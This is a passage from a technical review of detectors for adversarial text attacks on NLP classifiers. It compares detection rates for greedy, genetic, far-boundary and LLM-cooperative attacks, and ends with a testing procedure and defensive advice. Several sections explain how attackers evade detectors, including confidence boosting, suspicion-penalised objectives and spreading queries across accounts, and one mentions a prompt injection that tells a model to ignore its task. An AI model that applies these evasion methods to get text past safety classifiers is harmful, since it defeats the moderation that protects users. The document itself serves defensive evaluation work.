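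The practical case for RTD-Guard is stronger than these margins suggest. RDE and GradMask need access to the victim's internals, and WDR needs adversarial training data and a query for every word. RTD-Guard needs only the victim's probabilities and two queries, one of which the victim has to process anyway. It takes about four times as long as the victim alone (8.9 seconds), so Zhu and colleagues are generous in calling its running time "only marginally above" the victim's. An operator can save a little time by using the smallest ELECTRA model, which has 14 million parameters instead of 335 million. With that model, RTD-Guard took 29 seconds and caught 96.1% of TextFooler's examples on AG-News and 90.9% of BAE's.

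The F1 scores in the study are less useful than the detection rates. On Yelp, RTD-Guard has an F1 of 97.1 against the strict TextFooler, but a detector with a false positive rate of 10% can reach at most 95.2. Zhu and colleagues must therefore have used a different threshold for F1, probably their default of 0.09.

Detection rates sometimes differ between studies. Zhu and colleagues report that RDE caught 95.8% of TextFooler's examples on Yelp, whereas Yin and colleagues report 72.0% for the same detector, attack and type of victim model. On AG-News, the two studies differ by only 0.2 points. The cause is unclear, but Yin and colleagues generated their own adversarial examples, and the two victim models may have been trained differently. The 24-point gap on Yelp is larger than most differences between detectors, so detectors can only be ranked safely within a single study. Zhu and colleagues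 tested neither ADDMU nor LAROUSSE, so it remains unclear how RTD-Guard compares with them.

The RTD-Guard study left out SST-2, the dataset on which earlier detectors did worst. The median SST-2 sentence has 16 words, so masking five tokens would hide almost a third of it. Masking would often change the predictions on unedited sentences too, so RTD-Guard would probably need to use fewer masks and might lose much of its lead. The study excludes character-level attacks, on the grounds that spellcheckers can filter them, and tests only BERT as the victim model. The discriminator also works in only one language, so a multilingual classifier would need a discriminator for each language it accepts.

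## What makes an example hard for a detector

How easily a detector catches an adversarial text depends mainly on what the attack tries to achieve and when it stops. Whether a genetic algorithm, a trained policy or a greedy loop does the searching seems to matter much less. Wang and colleagues, who developed RS&V, ran two greedy and three evolutionary attacks against BERT on AG-News. If evolutionary search left a mark of its own, the F1 scores for those three attacks should stand apart from the others:

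| Detector | PWWS (greedy) | TextFooler (greedy) | Genetic | Particle swarm | Hard-label genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | 82.5 | 91.5 | 82.9 | 88.0 | 90.5 |
| RS&V | 88.8 | 96.2 | 90.4 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

For both detectors, all three evolutionary attacks fall between the two greedy ones.

Detection rates can differ far more among greedy attacks. In the AG-News part of the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, who developed RDE, the perplexity test detected 75.7% of TextFooler's examples, 70.8% of PWWS's, 32.8% of the strict TextFooler's and 31.2% of BAE's. All four attacks rank the words and replace them one at a time, but they differ in their candidate replacements or their constraints.

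Changing the attack's goal has a large effect whichever search method the attacker uses. Wang and colleagues repeated their five attacks on a small convolutional network, with FGWS correcting the label of any text it flagged. When the attacks targeted only the classifier, 75.8% to 80.0% of the texts received the correct label. When they targeted the classifier and FGWS together, 42.7% to 50.9% did. The change of goal lowered this share by 27 to 34 points for every attack, while the five attacks differed by at most about eight points under the same goal. This is probably because FGWS looks for rare words, so an attacker who sees its response can switch to common ones. With RS&V in place of FGWS, the drop was less than four points. Wang and colleagues suggest that RS&V's random replacements make it harder for a search to find a good direction.

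These comparisons aren't fully controlled, because the five attacks also use different candidates. None of the attacks uses reinforcement learning, but a detector of this kind takes only the finished text as input, so a given sentence is equally hard to detect whether a policy or a genetic search produced it.

### Stopping at the boundary

Most attacks stop as soon as the predicted label changes. In a two-class task, the victim may then give the wrong class a probability of only 51%, which is unusually low for a clean text. *DA³* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) plots the victim's confidence on SST-2 and on MRPC, a paraphrase-detection dataset. Confidence was above 0.9 for most of the original texts in both datasets, but below 0.6 for most of BERT-Attack's examples on MRPC.

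The same trace appears in images. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) pointed out that adversarial images are often easy to recognise if the attack stops when the wrong class reaches a probability of about 50%.

Density detectors such as RDE also partly detect this trace. BERT's last layer computes the class scores as a linear function of the internal representation that RDE uses. A text that the victim classifies with low confidence therefore tends to lie between the clusters, where there are few training examples. Yin and colleagues found that the adversarial texts RDE caught had a small gap in probability between the two most probable classes, while those it missed often had a large gap.

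The hard-label genetic attack should leave an especially strong trace of this kind because its restoration step moves the text back almost to the decision boundary.

DeepWordBug can make a classifier confident in the wrong label. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018), which introduced the attack, reports a test on Enron spam with a limit of 30 character edits. The victim classifier misclassified 90% of the adversarial texts with a confidence above 0.9, probably because the attack made more edits than it needed to change the label. In a news example from the same paper, "could" became "co_ld" and "reform" became "ref_rm", and the prediction changed from world news with 82% confidence to science and technology with 81%. A spellchecker can distinguish the altered text from the original, but a detector that looks only at confidence can't.

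### Continuing past the boundary

Yin and colleagues tested what happens if an ordinary attack doesn't stop at the first label change. They kept the usual definition of an adversarial example and added one condition:

$$F_{f(x^*)}(x^*) \geq \epsilon.$$

A far-boundary example is an adversarial text for which the victim model gives its wrong answer a probability of at least $\epsilon$. Yin and colleagues chose $\epsilon = 0.9$ for SST-2, Yelp and AG-News, and 0.7 for SNLI, so that the model's average confidence on these examples roughly matched its average on clean texts.

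In one example, the Steelers, an American football team, "still rock with six rings". Replacing "rock" with "trembles" changes the prediction, with 57% confidence. Replacing "still" with "again" as well raises the confidence to 95%.

The table shows the results for TextFooler on SST-2 with BERT as the victim. As before, the detection rates are at a false positive rate of 10%:

| Detector | Detection rate, stops at label change | Detection rate, continues to 90% | AUC, stops at label change | AUC, continues to 90% |
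|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 64.0% | 31.2% | 88.0 | 81.9 |
| RDE | 62.9% | 31.9% | 86.5 | 81.5 |
| FGWS | 62.9% | 61.8% | 76.5 | 77.9 |
| ADDMU | 67.1% | 62.0% | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Perplexity | 31.2% | 41.9% | 72.4 | 80.6 |

(Another table in the same paper gives 59.4% instead of 62.0% for ADDMU.) The two detectors that depend on distance from the boundary lose about half their detections. FGWS hardly changes, because higher confidence doesn't make the substitute words more common. The perplexity test improves, since the attack has to make more or stranger replacements to reach 90%.

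ADDMU still detects many far-boundary examples because it varies both the text and the network, while the search raises the victim's confidence for only one version of each. Varying the network is more robust than varying the text, though. On SNLI, the detection rate for masking words fell from 59.6% to 31.6%, while the rate for switching off parts of the network fell only from 65.1% to 60.2%. The combined detector fell from 68.9% to 53.6%, so it would have detected more of these examples without the masking.

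Yin and colleagues write that ADDMU keeps more than 90% of its performance or even improves, which is true of its AUC but not of several detection rates. Against TextBugger on SST-2, for instance, the detection rate dropped from 73.3% to 50.5%.

Their phrase "worse than random guess" overstates the losses of the older detectors because it rests on F1, as explained earlier. The phrase is more nearly true for maximum softmax probability against BAE on SST-2. That detector's detection rate fell from 45.1% to 12.8%, close to the 10% that flagging texts at random would give, but its AUC was still 70.4.

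The choice of metric also explains part of an apparent disagreement with the earlier study of RDE. In that study, Yoo and colleagues let TextFooler continue past the boundary on IMDB reviews, and RDE's AUC on BERT fell from 97.7 to 94.7. Yin and colleagues call the problem more severe. In their own test on SST-2, the AUC fell by 5.0 points, which isn't very different from the earlier 3.0, but the fall looks much worse when measured as a detection rate.

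The size of the effect varies between settings. On AG-News, far-boundary search reduced the detection rate of the maximum softmax probability against TextFooler from 95.2% to 82.0% with BERT as the victim, but from 93.5% to 30.5% with RoBERTa. For BAE on Yelp, the detection rate did not fall (68.3% before and 69.1% after). A tester therefore can't assume that one fixed confidence threshold will make an attack equally hard to detect in every setting.

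### What the extra confidence costs

The extra confidence had little effect on TextFooler's performance. On SST-2, its success rate fell from 95.1% to 94.8%, and its average number of queries rose from 95 to 108. The effect on weaker attacks was larger. On SNLI, the success rate of the character-level attack by Pruthi and colleagues fell from 74.4% to 50.9%.

The study's own measures showed little change in quality. Raters scored how well the edits preserved the meaning of SST-2 sentences, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 3.96 to 3.90. The increase in grammar errors was also about the same. But these averages cover three attacks with only 50 examples each, so they could easily hide a moderate loss for one attack.

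Yin and colleagues do not report relabelling the far-boundary examples, so part of the fall in detection may come from edits that actually changed a review's sentiment. Most of the fall is probably real, though, because the meaning scores are so similar.

### Training an attack to look normal

*DA³* (Distribution-Aware Adversarial Attack) tries to remove two traces of an attack by training a language model to suggest replacements that keep the victim model's confidence high and the text close to the training data. It uses neither a genetic algorithm nor reinforcement learning. The attacker has white-box access and can use gradients.

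The attack starts from the victim's own BERT or RoBERTa network and adds a small set of trainable parameters, leaving the original ones frozen. During training, it masks up to 30% of the tokens, has the network fill the gaps, and passes the result to the frozen classifier. Training minimises the sum of a confidence loss and a distance loss. For one text with correct class $y$ and wrong class $y'$, the confidence loss is

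$$L_{\text{MSP}} = \frac{e^{F_y(x^*)}}{e^{F_y(x^*)} + e^{F_{y'}(x^*)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{F_{y'}(x^*) - F_y(x^*)}}.$$

In a two-class task, this loss is 0.50 when both classes have a probability of 50%, and 0.31 when the wrong class reaches 90%. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss after the label changes. The distance loss is the logarithm of the Mahalanobis distance to the training data.

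The attack is a ranked greedy search much like BERT-Attack, with the trained network supplying the candidates. Although the training objective rewards high confidence, the search stops at the first replacement that changes the label, even if confidence is low.

Wang, Dong and colleagues measure the result with the non-detectable attack success rate (NASR), the share of all attacked texts that both fool the victim and escape a given detector:

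$$\text{NASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{failed attacks} + \text{successes that the detector catches}}{\text{all attacked texts}}.$$

This is a useful number for someone who wants to know how many bad texts get through. It is less useful for judging stealth, because an attack can raise its NASR simply by succeeding more often. Dividing NASR by the ordinary success rate gives the share of successful examples that escape. The last column below contains this calculation for BERT on SST-2, with the maximum softmax probability as the detector:

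| Attack | Success rate | NASR | Successes that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 95.16% | 53.47% | 56.2% |
| DeepWordBug | 81.89% | 57.57% | 70.3% |
| DA³ | 77.17% | 54.22% | 70.3% |
| TextBugger | 68.61% | 37.34% | 54.4% |
| BERT-Attack | 58.44% | 33.62% | 57.5% |
| A2T | 40.32% | 20.72% | 51.4% |

DA³ does better than the other word-replacement attacks, but its successful examples escape the confidence detector no more often than those of DeepWordBug, which only makes typos. In the main experiment, DeepWordBug's successful examples escaped this detector at least as often as DA³'s for every combination of the four datasets and two victim models. One possible explanation is that a typo can make an influential word unrecognisable, so a single edit may move the victim's prediction well past the decision boundary.

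On SST-2, adding the confidence loss lowered the attack's success rate from 98.3% to 77.2% and the detection rate, the share of successful attacks that the detector caught, from 51.9% to 29.7%. On the other three datasets, it lowered the detection rate by less than two points. A simpler loss, which just trains the network towards the wrong label, did better on SST-2, with a success rate of 80.9% and a detection rate of 22.1%.

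The detector's threshold is unclear. Wang, Dong and colleagues say they set it at a "99% False Positive Rate" on the training data to avoid flagging original texts. Taken literally, this would flag almost every clean text, so they probably mean that 99% of the training texts pass, which is a false positive rate of 1%. The paper doesn't report the rate on new clean texts, which would probably be higher because victim models tend to be most confident on the texts they were trained on.

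Some of the apparent evasions are also invalid. CoLA, one of the four datasets, labels sentences as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable. In one example, DA³ changed "The car was driven by John to Maine" to "The car was amounted by John to Maine", and the victim model changed its label from acceptable to unacceptable. The new label is correct for the edited sentence, and examples like this make the NASR of 93.7% on CoLA hard to interpret.

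Wang, Dong and colleagues also tested the texts made to attack BERT on Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter language model. The attacks succeeded much less often on SST-2 (29.4% for DA³), but the confidence detector caught less than 6% of the successes for every attack compared. One possible cause is that the searches had stopped at BERT's decision boundary, so there was no reason for the texts to lie close to Llama 2's. Another is that Llama 2 is less confident on clean texts, which would make the detector's threshold more lenient.

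### Detectability as an objective

An attacker can include a detector in any of the search methods described here. The simplest way is to change the stopping rule, as in the far-boundary test. A genetic algorithm then keeps evolving the population until its fittest member reaches the required confidence. The fitness function doesn't need to change, because it already rises with the probability of the wrong class.

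In reinforcement learning, the reward determines how much the victim's confidence matters in training the policy. The default reward of Chen and colleagues includes the full drop in the probability of the correct class. If this probability starts at 95%, lowering it to 45% adds 0.50 to the reward and lowering it to 5% adds 0.90, so training favors larger drops. XARELLO instead gives a reward of 1 as soon as the label changes, so an edit that leaves the victim 51% confident in the wrong label is rewarded as much as one that leaves it 95% confident. Whatever the reward, the search that uses the trained policy may stop early, as it does in RL-ATTACK and DA³.

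To include other traces, an attacker can subtract a suspicion score $s(x^*)$, such as the output of a language-model check or of the detector itself:

$$J(x^*) = F_{y'}(x^*) - \lambda\, s(x^*).$$

The same $J$ can serve as a fitness or as a reward. Choosing the weight $\lambda$ raises the same difficulty as weighting similarity in a reward. In an invented example, suppose one detector flags texts with a confidence below 0.70, and another flags texts whose wording has a suspicion score above 0.60:

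| Text | Probability of wrong class | Wording suspicion | Flagged by | J, λ = 0.5 | J, λ = 1 | J, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.35 | Confidence | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.75 | Wording | 0.57 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.55 | Neither | 0.51 | 0.23 | −0.05 |

Only C escapes both detectors, and it scores highest only if the weight $\lambda$ is between 0.80 and 1.15. Below that range B scores highest, and above it A does. Hard limits on both scores would select C directly, but they give a search no guidance while all of its texts are over a limit. A multi-objective genetic search would avoid the choice by keeping all three texts.

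### Removing one trace can strengthen another

Like Text B, real attacks often gain confidence but end up with more suspicious wording. When Yin and colleagues moved from ordinary to far-boundary search, the perplexity test's detection rate rose in 12 of 16 combinations of attack and dataset, including all eight with word-replacement attacks. Most of the exceptions came from the character-level attack by Pruthi and colleagues. Misspelled text already has high perplexity, so another typo may add little.

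The trade-off also works in the other direction. On IMDB, the strict TextFooler was harder to detect from its wording than the original but slightly easier for RDE to detect. The same happened on AG-News, where RDE's detection rate rose from 95.8% to 98.2%. The strict version permits so few edits that its texts probably only just cross the victim model's decision boundary. It also succeeds on far fewer texts, so some of the difference may come from which texts remain in the sample.

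Yoo and colleagues tested RDE against a stronger attack that continued until the victim completely misclassified the text. The resulting examples evaded RDE, but they had more grammatical errors and higher perplexity, and were less similar to the originals, so a reader or a detector that checks wording would have had a better chance of noticing them.

Hendrycks and Gimpel found a similar trade-off on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They required the class probabilities of adversarial images to be as spread out as those of clean images, to within one standard deviation. This raised the average size of the change from 0.43 to 1.38 and lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 83%. They concluded that attackers can evade any single narrow measure, and recommended combining several detectors so that evading one makes the changes easier for another to detect. The advice seems sound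 for text too, provided that the detectors measure different things. Adding RDE to a confidence detector helps less than adding FGWS or a perplexity test, because far-boundary search weakens both RDE and the confidence detector.

*DA³* provides weaker evidence of a trade-off. Its confidence and distance losses often moved in opposite directions from one training step to the next, though both fell over the whole run. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that the distance loss pulls a text back towards the original, and an exact copy of the original can't fool the victim model.

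### Typos, substitutions and paraphrases compared

The table below compares four kinds of attack on AG-News with BERT as the victim. The percentages are detection rates that Yin and colleagues measured at a false positive rate of 10%. The typo figures are for the attack by Pruthi and colleagues, and the ranges for greedy substitution cover TextFooler and BAE. "Far" refers to the far-boundary versions. Wang and colleagues did not fix the false positive rate, so their F1 scores aren't comparable with the percentages. Entries marked "inferred" are based on how the attacks work and still need testing.

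| Trace | Typos | Greedy substitutions | Genetic combinations | Paraphrases from a trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd wording (perplexity) | Measured: 31%; far 28% | Measured: 31–76%; far 46–83% | Inferred: similar to greedy attacks with the same candidates | Inferred: weak if the policy stays close to a fluent language model |
| Rare words (FGWS) | Inferred: strong, as most misspellings are rare | Measured: 65–83%; far 73–85% | Measured: F1 of 82.9 | Inferred: weak |
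| Low confidence (maximum softmax probability) | Measured: 76%; far 49% | Measured: 95–96%; far 79–82% | Inferred: strong if the search stops at the label change | Inferred: depends on whether the reward keeps rising afterwards |
| Unusual representation (RDE) | Measured: 77%; far 60% | Measured: 96%; far 69–72% | Inferred: rises and falls with low confidence | Unknown |
| Fragile prediction | Measured: 96%; far 79% (random masking) | Measured: 98–99%; far 85–97% (random masking) | Measured: F1 of 90.4 (RS&V) | Inferred: weaker, because the effect is spread over the whole sentence |

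On AG-News, fragility under random masking remains the most detectable sign of an attack that continues past the decision boundary, but the texts in that dataset are fairly long. On SNLI, where texts are shorter, random masking caught only 32% of TextFooler's far-boundary examples and 14% of those from Pruthi's attack.

The paraphrase column contains no measurements, although paraphrases may be the hardest kind to detect. A paraphraser can avoid rare words and clumsy replacements without knowing anything about the detector, because its language model tends to produce ordinary sentences. It also has more freedom to change what the text says. Anyone testing detectors on paraphrases would therefore need to relabel the texts especially carefully, or they could mistake a real change of meaning for a successful evasion.

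## Testing a detector against genetic and learned attackers

Most published detection rates come from greedy attacks, so a tester who expects a genetic search or a trained policy has few results to consult. The main tables for ADDMU and *DA³* include neither kind of attack. Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on four greedy attacks, the only attacks in the benchmark they used. They list Vijayaraghavan and Roy's reinforcement-learning rewriter among the character-level attacks that a spellchecker can often filter, although the rewriter also paraphrases.

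Computing time is a likely reason for the gap. When Morris and colleagues tested the attacks in TextAttack, they used 1,000 texts from most datasets but only 100 from IMDB, because genetic and swarm attacks took more than four days to process 1,000 reviews, or about six minutes per review.

### Detection rates for genetic and swarm attacks

The clearest comparison comes from Mozes and colleagues, who developed FGWS, the detector that looks for rare words. They ran Alzantot's genetic attack and the greedy attack PWWS against RoBERTa, and tested both FGWS and the older detector DISP on the results:

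| Data | Detector | False positive rate | Detected: PWWS | Detected: genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | FGWS | 9.3% | 76.4% | 81.5% |
| IMDB | DISP | 9.4% | 66.2% | 70.4% |
| SST-2 | FGWS | 11.4% | 65.6% | 57.0% |
| SST-2 | DISP | 11.9% | 59.6% | 57.2% |

Both detectors caught more of the genetic examples on IMDB and fewer on SST-2. For FGWS, the differences are too large to be due to chance, since each rate is based on roughly 700 to 1,000 examples.

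The IMDB result fits the way FGWS works. The typical word that the genetic attack put into a review occurred about 40 times in the training data, compared with about 80 for PWWS. On SST-2 the genetic attack's substitutes were again rarer, yet FGWS caught fewer of them. This may be because the attack did poorly on SST-2 at first, so Mozes and colleagues doubled the permitted distance between a word and its substitute, from 0.5 to 1.0. A frequent synonym of a distant substitute is less likely to restore the original meaning. If this is right, the lower detection rate comes from the permitted edits, not the genetic search.

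Wang and colleagues, who developed the voting detector RS&V, provide the broadest evidence. The AG-News results with BERT given earlier come from a larger test of three detectors, with three datasets (AG-News, IMDB and Yahoo! Answers) and three victims (a small convolutional network, BERT and RoBERTa). The table averages their F1 scores over the nine combinations of dataset and victim:

| Detector | PWWS (greedy) | TextFooler (greedy) | Genetic | Particle swarm | Hard-label genetic |
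|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISP | 69.0 | 71.1 | 74.5 | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| FGWS | 83.8 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| RS&V | 91.5 | 93.9 | 92.3 | 94.6 | 94.2 |

PWWS was the hardest attack for all three detectors to catch, so the larger test also shows no sign that evolutionary search makes text harder to detect.

Small differences in the table mean little, though, because Wang and colleagues did not fix the false positive rate and don't report how many clean texts they used for each attack. F1 tended to be higher for attacks that succeeded more often. With RoBERTa on Yahoo! Answers, RS&V had an F1 of 86.8 against TextFooler, which cut the victim's accuracy to 41.7%, and 92.2 against the swarm, which cut it to 15.2%. The ratio of adversarial to clean texts could produce this pattern by itself. A detector that catches 95% of adversarial texts and flags 5% of clean ones has an F1 of 95.0 if the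 two groups are equal in size, but 92.7 if there are half as many adversarial texts as clean ones.

A detector trained on adversarial examples may not need examples from genetic attacks to detect those attacks. *The Best Defense is Attack* (2023) reports that a detector trained on BAE, PWWS and TextFooler generalised well to particle swarm and to IGA, a genetic attack. Mosca and colleagues found that their detector generalised to victim models it had not been trained on, though its F1 score occasionally fell below 90 on simpler networks.

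None of the detector studies discussed here ran a comparable test of a classifier's detector on text from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. In the related field of detecting machine-written text, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) found in *StealthRL* that detectors do far worse against a paraphraser trained to evade them.

### Attacks written by cooperating language models

In *From Insight to Exploit* (November 2025), Sultana, Rashid and colleagues tested a different kind of attacker, in which language models handle separate steps. One explains why the victim gave its answer, a second turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth scores the rewrite's similarity to the original from 1 to 10. If the rewrite fails, the models receive the result as feedback and try again, for up to eight rounds. In a simpler version, the model that rewrites the text also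 does the analysis.

These attacks are relevant here because they produce fluent paraphrases, for which detection rates are otherwise missing. They are not genetic, since they keep no population of texts, nor are they trained by reinforcement learning, since all the feedback goes into the prompts and the models' parameters never change.

Sultana and colleagues tested attacks on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B using spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false news claims. They then asked a language model whether each text contained subtle, intentional modifications. With GPT-4o, this detector missed 92% to 100% of the successful attacks, depending on the dataset and the version of the attack. It caught every case of a cruder attack, which inserts a prompt telling the victim model to ignore its task and give a particular answer.

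This contrast is less clear than it looks. The crude attack rarely worked on GPT-4o, and its success rates imply that the detector's perfect score there is based on seven texts from two datasets. Llama-3-70B provides better evidence, because the detector again caught every injected prompt, out of about 440. Sultana and colleagues also gave the detector different instructions for the two attacks. For the crude one, they told it to look for injected prompts.

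The samples of rewritten text are also small. The 92% miss rate comes from 25 texts, of which the detector caught two, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 98%.

In nine of the ten GPT-4o comparisons, the detector flagged clean texts more often than attacked ones. On toxic comments, for instance, it flagged 26% of the clean texts and 4% of the rewritten ones. The clean texts were probably the originals of the attacked ones, so the detector seems to have reacted to offensive language rather than to editing. A perplexity test with a false positive rate of 1% did little better, missing over 90% of the rewritten texts in 18 of 20 comparisons. Flagging 1% of texts at random would miss 99%.

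Many of these misses may not be attacks at all. Sultana and colleagues found that hateful and toxic texts had become less aggressive, and that placeholders had often replaced the links and phone numbers in spam. In one example, the rewriting model followed an instruction to remove any hateful or offensive language from a tweet. In another, a false claim that a congressman "is responsible for" a federal loan guarantee became a claim that he "supported" it, which may have a different label. The paper reports no relabelling by people, and a similarity score from a language model is a weak substitute. The study therefore shows that these detectors can't recognise a fluent rewrite, but not how many harmful texts would get past them.

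### Why a fixed set of examples overstates protection

In the usual test, the attacker fools the victim first and the detector sees the results afterwards. Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, offer ready material for such a test, with 1.5 million successful attacks from twelve methods against three classifiers. Nothing in such a collection was selected for its ability to evade the detector under test. An adaptive attacker has a stricter condition for success. If $D(x^*) = 1$ means that the detector flags a text, the attacker now needs

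$$f(x^*) \neq f(x), \quad C_i(x, x^*) = 1 \ \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad D(x^*) = 0.$$

Even an attacker who learns nothing from rejections gains from trying again. Suppose a detector catches 90% of adversarial texts and the attacker has ten adversarial versions of one message. If the detector's decisions were independent, it would catch all ten with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, so at least one would get through about 65% of the time. Versions of the same message resemble each other, so the real chance that one gets through is probably lower. A search that uses each rejection to choose the next attempt can do better than these blind attempts.

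How much better depends on what the attacker can observe:

- An attacker who sees only whether a message got through has enough for the hard-label genetic attack of Maheshwary and colleagues. A text becomes admissible only if it fools the victim and passes the detector, and the rest of the search stays the same. A policy can learn from the same signal if rejected texts earn no reward.
- An attacker who sees the detector's score can include it in the fitness or the reward, as described earlier.
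- An attacker who sees no response at all may still have a copy of the detector. RTD-Guard uses a public ELECTRA model without changes, so anyone can find out which words it considers suspicious. Its published threat model lets the attacker query the victim but doesn't consider an attacker who knows about the detector.

Wang and colleagues are among the few to have run this test with genetic attacks. FGWS became much less effective when the attacks targeted both it and the classifier. The undefended network classified 34.8% to 43.6% of the attacked news items correctly, depending on the attack, and FGWS raised this by only 5 to 16 points. With RS&V, the network classified at least 81.4% of the items correctly.

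Mozes and colleagues had tried something similar in a preliminary experiment, which allowed only substitutes as frequent as the words they replaced. The attacks became much less effective. The later result is a better guide to how much evading FGWS weakens an attack, because the preliminary experiment's rule was stricter than an attacker needs. FGWS doesn't change words above its frequency threshold, so a substitute can be rarer than the original and still evade detection.

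RS&V's result is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset and one small network and needs a harder test. The detector also replaces words at random, so the same text can get a different answer each time, while ordinary search methods are designed for answers that stay the same. An attacker could submit each candidate several times and average the answers, which would reduce the noise but require more queries. Wang and colleagues report no such attack.

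*DA³* and the far-boundary tests cover a middle case, in which the attacker knows what detectors tend to look for but never queries the detector in use.

### How many alarms are right

As noted earlier, precision falls when adversarial texts are rare. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs is adversarial, a detector with a true positive rate $T$ and a false positive rate $F$ has

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi) F}.$$

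On SST-2, the ADDMU detector has a true positive rate of 62% against TextFooler's far-boundary examples and a false positive rate of 10%. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 inputs were adversarial, a detector with these rates would raise 620 correct alarms and, from the 999,000 clean inputs, 99,900 false ones. Only 0.6% of its alarms would be correct. A person spending 30 seconds on each alarm would need about 840 hours to check them all.

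A stricter threshold helps, as the next table shows. It assumes that the detector still catches 62%, which is optimistic.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,900 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 5.8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 38.3% |

For half of the alarms to be right, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.06%, or one false alarm in roughly 1,600 clean texts. Real detectors also catch fewer attacks as the threshold gets stricter. Mozes and colleagues tested FGWS at false positive rates of 1% and 5%, and its lowest detection rate on IMDB was 33.6%. With that detection rate and a false positive rate of 1%, there would be 336 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so 3.3% of the alarms would be right.

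The share of alarms that are correct depends on how much of the traffic is hostile. If an attacker floods the service until one input in ten is adversarial, 41% of the original detector's alarms are correct, even with a false positive rate of 10%. An operator might therefore use the detector only when there are other signs of a campaign, or only on messages from new accounts.

### A test procedure

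1. Fix the false positive rate on clean data. Choose the highest rate the service can tolerate, set the threshold on one sample of clean texts and measure the rate on another. Both samples should come from the service's own traffic, because slang, names and typos can raise false alarms that film reviews would not reveal. Low rates need large samples. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ clean texts, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is about $3/n$, so it takes 3,000 clean texts without a single false alarm to support a claim of 0.1%.

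2. Run greedy, genetic and learned attacks on the same source texts, with the same candidates, filters and query limit wherever possible. Otherwise a difference in detection may come from the permitted edits, as it may have done for FGWS on SST-2. The learned attacks should include a policy that replaces words and one that paraphrases, since these probably leave different traces. Train each with several random seeds. If training is too expensive, the results should list learned attacks as untested.

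3. Include far-boundary examples, and report these results separately from those of attacks that stop at the label change.

4. Remove invalid examples with the relabelling procedure described earlier, using larger samples for paraphrases.

5. Repeat the attacks with the detector in the loop. Give the attacker whatever the real service would reveal, and then, as a harder test, the detector's score. For a randomised detector, allow repeated submissions. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) ran a genetic attack, TextFooler and BERT-Attack directly against a defended classifier. Outside the main result it used only 100 texts, because a defended model slows the attacks down so much. The figure to report from this step is the share of all attempted texts that fool the victim, pass the detector and keep their correct label. A detection rate alone can mislead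 here, since an adaptive attacker may find fewer adversarial texts in the first place.

6. Report queries and intervals. Count the queries for failed attempts, for training a policy and for consulting the detector, along with the extra queries that the detector itself makes to the victim. For an attack limited to a fixed number of queries, show how success rises with that number.

The intervals in the last step are often wide. If a detector catches 186 of 300 adversarial texts, its detection rate is 62%, plus or minus 5.5 points. With 300 texts from each of two attacks, a difference of less than about eight points could be chance. A sample of 300 is feasible, since a genetic attack on that many IMDB reviews would take more than a day at the speed Morris and colleagues reported. Several adversarial versions of one source text count as one observation here. The bootstrap is a simple way to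 allow for this. It repeatedly draws source texts at random with replacement, recalculates the detection rate each time, and uses the spread of the results as the interval.

### Responding to an alarm

Rejecting a flagged text is the simplest response. In the example above, it would block 99,900 legitimate inputs to stop 620 attacks, which few services could accept. Rejection also gives an adaptive attacker a signal to learn from. A spam filter can reveal less by treating flagged messages exactly like spam, so the sender can't tell whether the classifier or the detector stopped a message, though the sender may still find out that it failed.

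A false alarm does much less damage to legitimate users when the response is a second prediction instead of a rejection. FGWS and RS&V both produce a new prediction along with the alarm. On text attacked by the genetic algorithm, FGWS raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 47.7% to 80.6% on IMDB reviews and from 40.8% to 61.7% on SST-2. RS&V raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews attacked by the swarm from 5.6% to 88.5%. Accuracy on clean text changed little. BERT scored 91.9% on untouched reviews without RS&V and 92.1% with it. Replacing rare words in every clean text lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 0.2 points on IMDB and 1.8 on SST-2.

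Correction works poorly on texts written by cooperating language models. Sultana and colleagues had a model paraphrase each text before classifying it again. For the full version of the attack on GPT-4o, paraphrasing restored the correct label for about a quarter of the texts in one spam dataset and 1.4% of the toxic comments. Language models tend to soften offensive text when they paraphrase it, so this defence can make the same kind of change as the attack.

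Human review makes sense when mistakes are serious and alarms are few. Reviewers should decide whether the message is spam or toxic, because edits are hard for people to recognize and matter little to the operator. If there are too many alarms, reviewers can start with the highest suspicion scores. An attacker who knows this will aim for a score just below the cut-off, so reviewers should also see a random sample of the texts below it.

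Limiting queries can hinder an attack even if the defender can't recognise any single text as adversarial. It hinders genetic and swarm searches most. Yu and colleagues allowed at most 2,000 queries per review and found that particle swarm succeeded on 60.3% of IMDB reviews with BERT as the victim. Zang and colleagues had reported 98.7% with HowNet candidates and no such cap. The studies differ in other settings too, so the cap may not explain the whole gap.

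Much lower caps are realistic for ordinary users, who rarely submit hundreds of versions of one message. Going by the query counts given earlier, a cap of 100 queries would stop most genetic searches on film-review sentences but far fewer ranked greedy attacks, and it would hardly affect a trained policy like XARELLO on short texts. Attackers can also spread their queries across many accounts or train against a similar model of their own. The cap should therefore apply to groups of near-identical messages as well as to individual senders.
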